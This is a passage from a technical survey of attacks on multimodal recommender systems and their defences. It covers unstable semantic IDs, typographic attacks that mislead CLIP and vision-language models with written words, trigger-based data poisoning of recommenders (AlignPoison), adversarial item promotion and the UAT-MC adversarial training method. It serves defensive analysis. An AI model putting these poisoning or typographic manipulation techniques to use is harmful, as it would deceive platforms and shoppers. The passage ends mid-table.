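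Several items can receive the same ID. In *SIDInspector*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined 23,742 musical products with three codebooks of 64 entries each. That allows 262,144 different IDs, but the products used only 3,749, and 97.7% of the products shared their ID with at least one other. Another method gave every product its own ID. Some systems add an extra code to separate items that would otherwise share an ID. Without that code, an attacker's item with the same ID as a bestseller might appear wherever the model generates that ID, depending on how the platform chooses between the items.

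### A small shift that changes both codes

The rucksack's fused embedding from the earlier example, (0.447, 0.894), shows how unstable the codes may be. Suppose the first codebook contains (0.2, 0.9) as codeword 1 and (0.7, 0.9) as codeword 2. The boundary is halfway between them, where the first entry is 0.45. The second codebook contains (0.25, 0) as codeword 1 and (−0.25, 0) as codeword 2.

The rucksack is 0.247 from the first codeword and 0.253 from the second, so its first code is 1. Subtracting the first codeword leaves (0.247, −0.006), which is closest to codeword 1 in the second codebook, so the ID is 1-1. The table compares the original listing with two edited versions.

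| Embedding | Cosine similarity to the original | Left after the first code | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), original | 1 | (0.247, −0.006) | 1-1 |
| (0.454, 0.891) | 0.99997 | (−0.246, −0.009) | 2-2 |
| (0.300, 0.954) | 0.987 | (0.100, 0.054) | 1-1 |

The first edit barely moves the embedding but takes it across the boundary. The residual then points in the opposite direction, so the second code changes too. The other edit moves the embedding much further without changing the ID. The codewords add up to (0.45, 0.9) for both 1-1 and 2-2, so the two IDs describe the same point, but a generative recommender still has to learn them as separate sequences.

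Tests that edit one modality at a time can also miss a joint effect near a boundary like this. Suppose a text edit alone raises the first entry from 0.447 to 0.449, and an image edit alone does the same. Neither changes the ID, but together they raise the entry to about 0.451, and the ID becomes 2-2. Each edit alone covers most of the distance to the boundary, but a tester who records only the codes, without measuring that distance, would judge both edits harmless.

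### The rewording experiment

In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with real product descriptions. For each item, they made a second version with the same words and field values but a different field order, for instance by moving the title before the description. The text-only experiment covered 7,050 baby products, 27,965 office products and 5,334 scientific products from Amazon, and eight ways of constructing semantic IDs.

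They first tested whether the text encoder could still match a reordered description to its item, by searching for the closest embedding among all the original descriptions. The correct item ranked first in 99.57% of cases according to the abstract, but the detailed results for three encoders range from 98.97% to 99.51%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With Sentence-T5, the encoder used for the main comparison, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions was 0.9939.

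The semantic IDs were much less stable. On average, 38.4% of items received a different ID, and this share ranged from 14.0% to 73.5% depending on the method and product category. The table shows the share of changed IDs for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Baby | Office | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-KMeans on normalised embeddings | 17.4% | 24.6% | 14.0% |
| RQ-KMeans | 20.4% | 29.3% | 17.5% |
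| DRQ | 35.4% | 42.3% | 29.5% |
| RQ-VAE | 54.5% | 53.9% | 45.7% |
| RQ-KMeans on RQ-VAE's compressed embeddings | 50.8% | 63.8% | 41.2% |

RQ-KMeans is fairly stable on the original embeddings, but the last row shows that it is about as unstable as RQ-VAE when given RQ-VAE's compressed embeddings. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the compression, which happens before the system chooses any codes. DRQ comes from *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Shopee paper that set out to diagnose unstable boundaries between codes. DRQ changed fewer IDs than RQ-VAE here, but more than plain RQ-KMeans.

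A platform might not have to give up accuracy for stability. Chen and colleagues compared designs under the same conditions and found that no design worked best on every dataset.

### Why the similarity test passes

The retrieval test only requires the reordered description to be closer to its own original than to any other product. Most products are far enough apart for this to hold even when the embedding shifts noticeably. An item keeps the same ID only if its embedding stays on the same side of every relevant boundary in every codebook, and some items will always lie close to a boundary.

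Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9939 are still about 0.11 apart, or 11% of their length. That is close to the 10% budget of the attack by Xian and colleagues described earlier. The shift matters even more for the later codes, because each subtraction usually leaves a shorter vector while the shift can stay the same size. In the rucksack example, the vector left after the first code has a length of only 0.247.

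A limit on similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will change an item's ID. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, treats a rewritten description as inconspicuous if its similarity to the original stays above 0.80. That study doesn't involve semantic IDs, but the same limit would allow much larger shifts than reordering the fields caused.

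The 38.4% figure counts any difference in an ID, so a change in only the last code counts as much as a change in every code. The new ID can also represent nearly the same place in the embedding space, as in the rucksack example. When Wang and Li rebuilt embeddings from the codes, items kept between 63.2% and 97.6% of their ten nearest neighbours after the reordering.

### What a changed ID does to recommendations

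Reordering fields isn't an attack. Nobody chose the order to promote a product, and the new IDs didn't move towards any particular target. An accidental change is likely to make an item disappear from recommendations, because the recommender has learned to generate the old ID.

Wang and Li tested this by giving items new IDs without retraining the recommender. TIGER generates each ID one code at a time using beam search, which in this experiment kept only the 50 most promising partial IDs after each code. For office products, these included the start of the new ID in 18.1% of cases after the first code, 0.04% after the second and none after the third. A repair that used a separate ranking of items to keep more partial IDs raised the figure after the third code to about 14%, but the complete IDs still never appeared.

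Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *SIDScope*. After a released update filled in missing codes, recall for new items stayed at zero without a matching update to the recommender.

An attacker who wants to promote an item would therefore need it to receive a useful ID, such as one that starts with the same codes as a bestseller's. The platform would also have to recompute the codes. If it then retrains the model, the outcome also depends on how the model learns to use the new ID. There appears to be no published study yet of an attacker who edits a listing's text, images or both to obtain a chosen semantic ID.

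### Attacks on codes elsewhere, and on purchase histories

Attacks on codes do exist for other kinds of data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies tokenizers, the models that convert images into codes. Code numbers have no useful gradient, so the attack shifts the embedding from which the codes are computed, and 100 steps are enough to fool classifiers that use the codes. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) includes an attack that pushes an image towards the nearest code boundary, using only the tokenizer's public weights. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), a small change to a recording grows as it passes through the encoder and produces an almost entirely different sequence of codes.

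These studies make an image-based attack on semantic IDs plausible, especially where the attacker can download the encoder. But promoting an item requires changing its codes to particular ones, whereas disrupting a classifier only requires making the codes wrong. A platform's codebooks are also usually private.

*AlignPoison*, the closest published attack on recommenders with semantic IDs, adds fake user histories to the training data and leaves the item's content unchanged. Each fake history ends with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the item to promote. After retraining, the recommender tends to suggest the promoted item to people who have just interacted with the trigger. The attacker can't see the recommender's parameters or how it assigns codes, but can query it to find commonly recommended items that already tend to lead to the trigger. The attacker places these items at the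 start of the fake histories.

When fake histories made up 0.5% of the training data, the promoted item's exposure in the top 10 rose by 36.7 percentage points on industrial products, 21.5 on office products and 23.2 on MicroLens, a multimodal dataset of short videos. These figures cover only histories that end with the trigger. If 2% of a platform's users had just viewed the trigger, a rise of 36.7 points among them would be about 0.7 points across all users.

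Much of the effect comes from pairing the trigger with the target. At 1% poisoning on industrial products, the attack scored 43.3 points with the trigger and 0.1 without it when the fake histories began with random items. Carefully chosen openings raised the score with the trigger to 52.4, but on office products they added only 0.4 points. A conventional sequential recommender might learn the same pairing, so these results don't show that semantic IDs make the attack easier.

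The fake histories were also hard to detect. A standard detector, set to flag 1% of genuine users, flagged at most 1.2% of the fake ones.

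## Words inside the product image: OpticalRec and typographic attacks

VLM4Rec turns a product's photograph into words, whereas OpticalRec, a 2026 system from the University of California, San Diego and several partner institutions, turns a product's text into part of an image. It draws the title, brand, category and price beneath the photograph and gives the combined image to a vision-language model. This works only because such models can read text in images, which also makes typographic attacks possible. In a typographic attack, someone adds words to an image to change how a model interprets it. The seller of the canvas rucksack could put a false printed label on it before photographing it, or add a line of text in an image editor, without changing the title or metadata.

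### Why image encoders respond to writing

CLIP learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs collected from the web (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*). Many captions repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the name over a shop, so reading those words is an easy way to find the right match. If the word "leather" appears in a photograph of a bag, an encoder trained this way may place the photograph closer to the text "leather", whatever the bag is made of.

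Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced where in CLIP this happens. They wrote the name of a wrong object on each photograph, then trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to predict either the real object or the written word. Accuracy for the real object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for the written word stayed low through the early layers, then rose steeply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer.

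The steep rise comes from a small number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that pass information between parts of the image. Hufe and colleagues scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention falls on writing:

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{writing}} a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t a_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $a_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the vector that summarises the whole image. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the others. The researchers switched heads off in order of score, kept the changes that made false labels less effective, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point.

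The final set contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on falsely labelled photographs by up to 22.06% on the main test. When the researchers instead made them attend more to the image patches, the written word had more influence, which is good evidence that the heads cause the effect. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also isolates components of the image encoder that carry written words. Intervening on them helped several larger vision-language models answer questions about images with misleading text.

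### The SCAM benchmark

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how often writing in real photographs misleads models. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words. Each photograph has two edited versions, one with the writing covered and one with the same word added digitally.

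Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten note lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the digital word lowered it by 36. The table shows some of these models and some larger ones that answer in text.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
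| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

OpenAI's CLIP model chose the written word about two times in three. Both LLaVA models use CLIP's image encoder, so the larger language model apparently makes up for much of the encoder's weakness. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on SCAM brought no clear improvement in a small follow-up experiment.

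Accuracy on the handwritten photographs depended heavily on the training data, ranging from 68.39% to 91.82% for a single architecture, ViT-B-16. The model scored 88.72% when trained on an unfiltered web collection, but 71.15% when the same collection was filtered to keep images that OpenAI's CLIP matched well with their captions. Such a filter probably favours images whose captions repeat the visible text, which would fit the explanation above. Accuracy also fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture.

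These figures come from tests in which the model chooses between two labels, one of which is the attacker's word. A recommender instead compares the image's embedding with a user's, so a shift large enough to reverse a label in SCAM might not lift an item over the ranking cut-off.

There seems to be no published SCAM score for a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how the newest models would do. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) used SCAM and two other attack benchmarks, but on older models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o's robustness also doesn't help a platform that computes its embeddings with a CLIP encoder or a small open model.

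### Drawing the right words on the picture

Accurate words on a product image might move its embedding closer to the product, just as false words can move it away. Jenq and Shen (2025), in *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, tested this on sneakers, handbags and basketball trading cards from a large online marketplace. They drew each product's title across its photograph only to compute the embedding, so shoppers never saw the altered picture. A language model first shortened long listings to title length. Each query was a listing with a picture and a title, and the system had to find the one matching product in a catalogue of up to 400,683.

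The table shows how often the right handbag came first. In the last two columns, the system adds an embedding of the title from a separate text encoder.

| Encoder | Photo | Photo with title drawn on | Photo, plus title embedding | Photo with title drawn on, plus title embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.50% | 8.10% | 22.85% | 25.15% |
| Perception Encoder | 8.70% | 18.20% | 24.35% | 29.55% |
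| SigLIP | 12.45% | 29.10% | 30.35% | 33.20% |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.50% | 23.90% | 7.55% | 12.75% |
| DINOv2 | 6.45% | 6.95% | – | – |
| DINOv3 | 8.90% | 7.50% | – | – |

With SigLIP, drawing the title on the photograph worked almost as well as encoding it separately. On sneakers the two were also close, at 75.23% and 76.84% accuracy, up from 45.47% for the plain photograph. On trading cards the drawn title raised accuracy only from 55.90% to 67.61%, perhaps because the cards already show the player's and team's names.

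The DINO models, which were trained on images without captions, gained almost nothing or got worse. This supports the idea that encoders respond to the meaning of written words because they were trained on captions.

The abstract overstates the results when it reports consistent improvements across model families. Using images alone, SigLIP 2 did better with the title drawn on them than without it, but adding a title embedding made its results far worse on handbags and trading cards. Jenq and Shen suggest that the model's newer training objectives may have disturbed the alignment between images and text, but say they have no firm evidence. A fault in how the experiment prepared text for this encoder would produce the same pattern.

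Larger text in the image worked better, by up to 15 points for SigLIP when it used the image alone, but the difference was much smaller once the system added a title embedding. The text's colour and position hardly mattered for most encoders, although text in the centre worked better with CLIP.

All the titles in this experiment were accurate and appeared on both the query and the product. When a seller adds a false word to one photograph, the query doesn't include that word to strengthen the match. In a recommender, though, the user's embedding often comes from items they clicked on, and the photographs of those items may contain the same word.

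### How OpticalRec encodes a product card

*OpticalRec* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to recommendation. For the rucksack, the system scales the photograph to a fixed height without distorting it, places it on a blank square canvas, and writes the title, brand, category and price below it, roughly as on an Amazon product page. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, encodes the finished image. The embedding goes into an existing recommender, which learns from purchase records as usual.

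Putting the metadata on a card differs from giving it to the model as a prompt, as TGQ-Former does, mainly in where text and image are first combined. With a prompt, a standard image encoder processes only the photograph, and the language model combines the result with the words later. When the words are on the card, the image encoder divides the whole card into patches, and patches of the photograph exchange information with patches of writing from the start. The language model then combines them again. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a card for a cat's Christmas outfit, on which the patches for "Cat", "Christmas" and "Clothes" draw on both the photograph and the text. This is a single chosen example, but the architecture certainly permits such exchanges.

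They also argue mathematically that a card preserves more information than late fusion. Let $x$ be the original image and text, $z$ the two separate embeddings, $q_{LF}$ their fused version and $q_{OR}$ OpticalRec's embedding. With $I$ for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(q_{OR};x) - I(q_{LF};x) = [I(q_{OR};x) - I(z;x)] + [I(z;x) - I(q_{LF};x)]$$

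The second bracket can't be negative, because processing $z$ further can't add information about $x$. The first bracket need not be positive, because two separate embeddings could in principle preserve everything about both inputs, including the information needed to work out how they relate. Wang and colleagues take it to be positive because separate encoders never process the image and text together. The layout adds no information about a particular item, since every card follows the same template. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether cards work better.

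### OpticalRec's results

Wang and colleagues used three Amazon datasets (baby products, pet supplies, and clothing with shoes and jewellery) and five recommenders. The table gives Recall@20 on pet supplies, where the gains were largest. The middle column, where the metadata is given as a prompt, is the fairest comparison because the main difference is whether the metadata is given as text or as pixels.

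| Recommender | Separate encoding, best fusion method | Metadata as a prompt | OpticalRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 10.00% | 9.94% | 9.97% |
| LATTICE | 10.42% | 10.46% | 10.84% |
| FREEDOM | 9.74% | 9.72% | 10.20% |
| BM3 | 9.12% | 9.06% | 9.47% |
| LGMRec | 9.63% | 9.72% | 10.10% |

Across all datasets and measures, OpticalRec beat the best alternative by a relative average of 2.12%, which is usually a fraction of a percentage point in absolute terms. An alternative was slightly ahead in two of the 45 comparisons, despite the paper's claim that OpticalRec wins throughout. With a second vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, the average gain was similar, at 2.51%.

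Drawing the cards adds little time. All 75,616 clothing cards took 57 minutes, not counting the time to encode them. Medium-sized cards of 544 by 544 pixels worked best. Adding up to 1,500 characters of product description improved results by a further 0.7% to 1.6%, and text recognition software could read these longer cards almost perfectly.

### What the robustness tests vary

Wang and colleagues describe OpticalRec as robust, based on three tests. They shuffled the positions of the four fields on half of the cards, made the letters on half of the cards 25% larger or smaller, and turned all the text black and white. Recall@20 stayed within 1% of its original value in every test. For example, FREEDOM's recall on pet supplies was 10.20% with the standard cards, 10.25% with shuffled fields, 10.14% with resized letters and 10.12% without colour.

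Changes in layout and colour moved recall by up to 1%, which is useful to know for a platform choosing a card design. That is nearly as large as the headline result, an average gain of 1.09% with VBPR, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated training runs.

The tests provide limited evidence about attacks because every card remained truthful. The rucksack's card still had the right title, brand, category and price, only in another order or size. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that varying the text's appearance matters less than varying its words. They took 600 images with misleading text, changed the text in ten ways, and asked two vision-language models questions about the images. On average, the models answered 57.08% of questions correctly with the original attack text. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised this to 64.64%.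 Replacing, scrambling or removing the words raised it to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% for images without any attack text.

OpticalRec's stability under changes of layout may help an attacker. A model that reads a true brand name equally well in any font will probably read a false one just as well, so the attacker may not need to match the platform's typeface or put the words in a particular place.

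The tests also measure the wrong outcome for this purpose, since promoting one rucksack would hardly change Recall@20. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained the recommenders on the altered cards. If they did, the results are even less informative about a listing that changes after training.

A test for typographic attacks would change the meaning of the words on a few target cards, leave the recommender unchanged, and measure the exposure of those items. It would need one version with a false metadata field, one with false words in the photograph, and one with both. On an OpticalRec card, all three are edits to the same picture. The image encoder can relate the metadata text to the words in the photograph, so their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jenq and Shen tested false text.

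### Why a check of the text fields misses these words

Many simple checks on listings use only the text fields, for example to search for banned terms or for brands that the seller has no right to use. If the seller changes only the photograph, these checks give the same result as before, however much the embedding changes.

The rucksack in the earlier two-dimensional example has a text vector of (0.8, 0.6) and an image vector of (0, 1), and its fused score for a user at (1, 0) is 0.447. If words in the photograph moved the image vector to (0.6, 0.8), the average of the two vectors would be (0.7, 0.7), and the score after rescaling would rise to 0.707. Rewriting the title to match the user perfectly gave the same score, but a text check could have caught that edit. The size of the shift is invented, and a real one would depend on the encoder, the word and how large the word appears.

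Once OpticalRec has drawn the card, nothing marks which words came from the platform's database and which were already in the seller's photograph. Even if the platform has verified the brand field, the image encoder receives that brand and a different one on the bag's label as the same kind of input. The vision-language model is frozen and never trains on these cards, so it cannot learn to rely more on the area below the photograph, where the verified text always appears.

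### What text recognition adds and misses

The obvious remedy is to run text recognition on every uploaded photograph and check the extracted words the same way as the title. The platform can also compare them with the brand and category fields. This would catch a rucksack with an unrelated brand name written across the picture, and it takes little enough effort to try first on listings from honest sellers. In SCAM, words added digitally had roughly the same effect as handwritten ones, so a platform can prepare test images without printing anything.

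Models can still fail to read text that people read easily. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which every letter combines two texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, people transcribed the shaded text correctly 96.3% of the time. Six current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did so at most 1% of the time, even with instructions that explained where to look. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text correctly 93.7% to 100% of the time.

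Reading each photograph at two or more sizes would deal with this particular style. The experiment measures transcription, not embeddings, so it is unclear whether the shaded text would influence a recommender. It might if the platform's encoder works at a lower resolution than its text reader.

Text recognition misses logos that suggest a brand without using letters, and pixel changes too small to notice. A harder problem is deciding which words are misleading, because honest sellers' photographs often contain text. A trading card has a player's name on it, a phone case may list the phones it fits, and many of the JD.com photographs used for TGQ-Former have coupons and slogans laid over the product. A rule that rejects any word missing from the product title would therefore flag many honest sellers.

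Removing all writing before encoding would avoid that decision, but it also discards useful information and can damage the picture around the words. Switching off CLIP's reading heads has a similar drawback. Hufe and colleagues recommend it where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading, which is probably not the case in a catalogue of trading cards. An encoder that can't read would also defeat the purpose of OpticalRec's card.

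Lu and colleagues' defence, QuISE, replaces suspicious words in an image with irrelevant ones. It makes two edited copies with different replacement words, asks the model the same question about each, and accepts the new answer only if both answers match. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. Across four models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused and made 0.5% to 1.1% of previously correct answers wrong.

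The method doesn't transfer directly to a recommender, which isn't given a question about each item. A platform could adapt it by replacing the words in a photograph, recomputing the embedding and measuring how far it moves. A large shift would show that the embedding depends on the words, and a person could then check whether they are true.

Comparing the words in the photograph with the listing's fields works best against a seller who changes only the photograph. If the seller also puts the false brand in the title, the two match and the comparison won't reveal the attack. To catch that, the platform needs evidence the seller didn't write, such as a brand registry, a category assigned by its own staff, or a second embedding of the photograph from an encoder with the attention heads that read text switched off.

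## Changing image and text features after training: the UAT-MC study

A check that compares a product's photograph with its title will miss a false claim that the seller puts in both. A platform can instead try to train the recommender so that such edits have less effect. Xian and colleagues' method, UAT-MC (untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination), alters items' image and text features during training and teaches the model to rank the items correctly anyway. Earlier researchers mostly attacked and defended one modality at a time.

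### Attacks on images or text alone

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, promoted new products by changing only their pictures. For each user, a model based on past interactions picked 1,000 candidates. The researchers added one new product to this shortlist, and a second model that uses images ranked it. They measured how many users then had the product in their top five, for three kinds of attack:

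- In the insider attack, INSA, the attacker knows the user embeddings and adjusts pixels to raise the product's predicted score across all users.
- In the expert attack, EXPA, the attacker knows only the image encoder. They choose a bestseller and adjust pixels until the product's features resemble the bestseller's.
- In the semantic attack, the attacker pastes a picture of the bestseller beside the product, which takes no access to any model.

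The table shows the average share of users reached by 1,000 new products in Amazon's menswear data. VBPR uses features from a ready-made image encoder, and DVBPR trains its own. AMR is VBPR with adversarial training, in which the model trains with deliberately disturbed inputs or parameters.

| Picture | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| Bestseller pasted in | 0.27% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
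| EXPA | 1.50% | 6.46% | 1.85% |
| INSA | 26.78% | 72.11% | 74.76% |

AMR did not protect against INSA, which reached nearly three times as many users under AMR as under plain VBPR. AMR's designers wanted to improve recommendations, not security, and in Liu and Larson's version the training perturbs the model's parameters, not the images.

The setup favours the attacker because the product is always on the shortlist and each pixel can change by up to 32 brightness levels, which is often visible. In a smaller test with a limit of four levels, INSA still reached 29% of users on VBPR, but only 0.5% on DVBPR.

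*Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) distinguishes attacks on the ranking, like these, from older ones that make a classifier mistake the product's category. The paper notes that a wrong category doesn't directly change an item's rank. When Liu and Larson tried category attacks on VBPR, exposure rose by at most 0.14 percentage points in the menswear data and 1.83 points on Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) includes image attacks that don't require access to the model. They reached more users when the attacker knew one item that all the targeted users had in their histories.

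Xian and colleagues cite two later text-only attacks, RecTextAttack and TextSimu, both from 2024. They use language models to rewrite an item's text so that it ranks higher in a recommender that uses text. One proposed defence uses GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the text again, but this does not counter changes to the image.

### Why image and text gradients can disagree

Xian and colleagues attack a trained model by changing an item's image and text features to maximise their smooth measure of exposure. This measure mainly rewards lifting the item over the cut-off in each user's list. The attacker sums all the users' gradients separately for the image features and the text features. Some users respond more to images and others to text, so different users may dominate the two sums. Xian and colleagues call this cross-modal gradient mismatch and argue that it weakens a joint attack, because the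 image moves towards one group's taste and the text towards another's.

Suppose the rucksack's seller wants to reach a hiker and a commuter. The hiker's score depends 90% on the image and 10% on the text, and rises as either vector moves towards (1, 0). The commuter's score depends 10% on the image and 90% on the text, and rises as either vector moves towards (0, 1). Summed over both users, the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) for the image and (0.1, 0.9) for the text. The cosine similarity between these two gradients is only 0.22.

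If the attacker moves each vector by 0.1 along its own gradient, both shoppers' scores rise by 0.091. If the attacker instead coordinates the steps by moving both vectors towards (1, 0), the hiker's score rises by 0.1 and the commuter's stays the same. When a shopper's score has to rise by 0.095 before the rucksack appears, coordination helps because it shows the rucksack to the hiker, while separate steps show it to nobody. When a rise of 0.09 is enough, separate steps show it to both shoppers, but coordinated steps still show it only to the hiker.

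More generally, when image and text have separate budgets, following each gradient separately is already the best small step for the whole objective. Aligning the gradients can help only over larger steps, where the gradients change along the way, so there is little reason to expect a big gain.

To measure the mismatch, Xian and colleagues calculate each user's influence on the total gradient, separately for images and text:

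$$\text{influence of user } u = \frac{g_u \cdot G}{\|G\| \sum_w \|g_w\|}$$

Here $g_u$ is the user's own gradient, $G$ is the total, and the sum runs over all users. A user's influence is large if $g_u$ is long and points the same way as $G$. The researchers take equal numbers of the most influential users for images and for text, then divide the number of users in both groups by the number in at least one. The average ratio was between 0.262 and 0.575, depending on the dataset and model.

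They conclude that the groups are largely distinct, which overstates the result. If two groups are the same size, a ratio of 0.575 means that about 73% of the users in each group also belong to the other, and even a ratio of 0.262 means that about 42% do.

The attack also worked better when the objective covered only one of these groups instead of all users. A simpler explanation may be that users for whom the item is already close to the cut-off tend to have the largest gradients and are the easiest to win over, whether they respond to images or text. Comparing each group with equally many users near the cut-off would help separate the two explanations.

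### How coordinated training works

The platform can't know during training which item someone will later try to promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. It starts from a normally trained model and repeats four steps:

1. Take a user, an item they chose and an item they didn't choose.
2. Calculate how the image and text features of both items would have to change for the model to rank them in the wrong order.
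3. Change the features in that direction, by up to 10% of each vector's length.
4. Update the model to rank the chosen item higher with both the original and the altered features.

The coordination takes place in the second step, where the attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{max} = \mathcal{L}'_{BPR} + \alpha\left[\cos(\Gamma_{v+}, \Gamma_{t+}) + \cos(\Gamma_{v-}, \Gamma_{t-})\right]$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}'_{BPR}$, is the ranking loss on the altered features, which is high when the model puts the unchosen item first. $\Gamma_v$ and $\Gamma_t$ are its gradients for image and text, and the signs + and − mark the chosen and the unchosen item. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the attack favours changes that bring the two gradients into line. In the fourth step, the model minimises

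$$\mathcal{L}_{min} = \mathcal{L}_{BPR} + \lambda \mathcal{L}'_{BPR} + \beta\|\Theta\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{BPR}$ is the loss on the original features, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered ones, and the last term keeps the model's parameters $\Theta$ small. The alternation between an attacker who maximises and a model that minimises gives min-max training its name. Xian and colleagues compare UAT-MC with UAT, the same training without the cosine terms.

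Their explanation for why the cosine terms should help has two weaknesses. First, the published algorithm computes each alteration from one user's example, which contains no rival groups of users to reconcile. Second, the image and text features come from unrelated encoders, a convolutional network and a Transformer. Unless the recommender first maps both to a common space, the twelfth entry of one gradient is unrelated to the twelfth entry of the other, so a high cosine doesn't show that both changes appeal to the same users.

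Aligning gradients may help an attack transfer to other models. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) adds a similar term to an attack on general vision-language models and reports that it improves transfer. Xian and colleagues' study couldn't detect this benefit because it gives the attacker full knowledge of the target, so the attacks never need to transfer.

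### A slightly stronger attack and a much stronger defence

Xian and colleagues ran experiments on two recommenders, VBPR and MMGCN, with three Amazon datasets: baby products, sports goods and clothing. In this study, VBPR joins each item's image and text features to its ID embedding. MMGCN builds a separate graph of users and items for each modality and passes features along its links. For each pairing of recommender and dataset, they picked 100 items with exactly five interactions and attacked them one at a time.

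The table shows Hit@50, the average share of users with the target in their top 50, under the ten-step PGD attack. The last two columns show results for the aligned attack on models with each kind of training.

| Model and dataset | Before attack | Plain attack | Aligned attack | After UAT | After UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, Baby | 0.667% | 4.111% | 4.143% | 2.451% | 1.544% |
| MMGCN, Baby | 0.622% | 3.399% | 3.421% | 0.516% | 0.520% |
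| VBPR, Sports | 0.025% | 7.253% | 7.279% | 0.029% | 0.026% |
| MMGCN, Sports | 0.024% | 0.572% | 0.581% | 0.044% | 0.041% |
| VBPR, Clothing | 0.036% | 1.419% | 1.438% | 0.312% | 0.038% |
| MMGCN, Clothing | 0.014% | 9.035% | 9.134% | 0.036% | 0.032% |

On the baby products, the plain attack on VBPR showed an obscure item to about 670 more of the 19,445 users, and alignment added about six users to that. Across the table, alignment raised exposure by 0.4% to 1.6% in relative terms, and the one-step FGSM attack gained at most a few per cent. Even if gradient mismatch exists, correcting it this way hardly makes the attack more dangerous.

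The defence results vary more. For VBPR on clothing, the aligned attack won over about 550 users per item without a defence, 110 with UAT and three with UAT-MC. Coordination also helped VBPR noticeably on baby products. In the other four cases, UAT alone removed almost all of the attack's effect, and adding coordination changed little.

The coordination term barely strengthens the attack, so it is odd that it sometimes improves the defence so much. It may help training in a way that has little to do with user groups. Or UAT-MC may simply have produced a model that is more robust but less accurate. On clothing, VBPR was less accurate after UAT-MC than after UAT, and UAT-MC has an extra setting to tune, $\alpha$. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy, over several training runs, would show whether coordination itself improves the defence.

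Both test attacks, FGSM and PGD, rely on gradients, which is another reason for caution. Xian and colleagues write that the training works partly by "disrupting the local gradient information on which attacks rely". A model can resist both attacks for that reason and still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries many edits and keeps the most effective one.

Protection also depends on the budget used in training. For VBPR on clothing, an FGSM attack with a 10% budget raised exposure by 3,558% without a defence. After UAT-MC training with budgets of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%, the same attack raised exposure by 2,487%, 522%, 124% and 27%, respectively. The experiments include no attack with a budget above 10%.

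The budget is also the same for image and text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* that treating all modalities alike makes a model less robust than it could be, because some modalities contribute more to its robustness than others.

The gain for MMGCN on sports goods under plain FGSM after UAT-MC needs checking, because the main results give 0.00% while the detailed results for the same budgets give 6.38%. The difference is tiny in absolute terms, since only about 0.03% of users saw these items to begin with.

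The main results don't settle whether to test image and text changes separately or jointly, mainly because every attack alters both. They don't show how much of the 4.111% an image-only or text-only attack would have achieved. In VBPR's original formula, image features add a separate term to each user's score. If text features enter the same way, the effects of the two changes on the score add up, and any difference between the joint result and the sum of the separate results comes from the cut-off.

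### What the protection costs in accuracy

The table shows Recall@10 without an attack, with one hidden item per user.

| Model and dataset | No defence | UAT | UAT-MC | Relative loss with UAT-MC |
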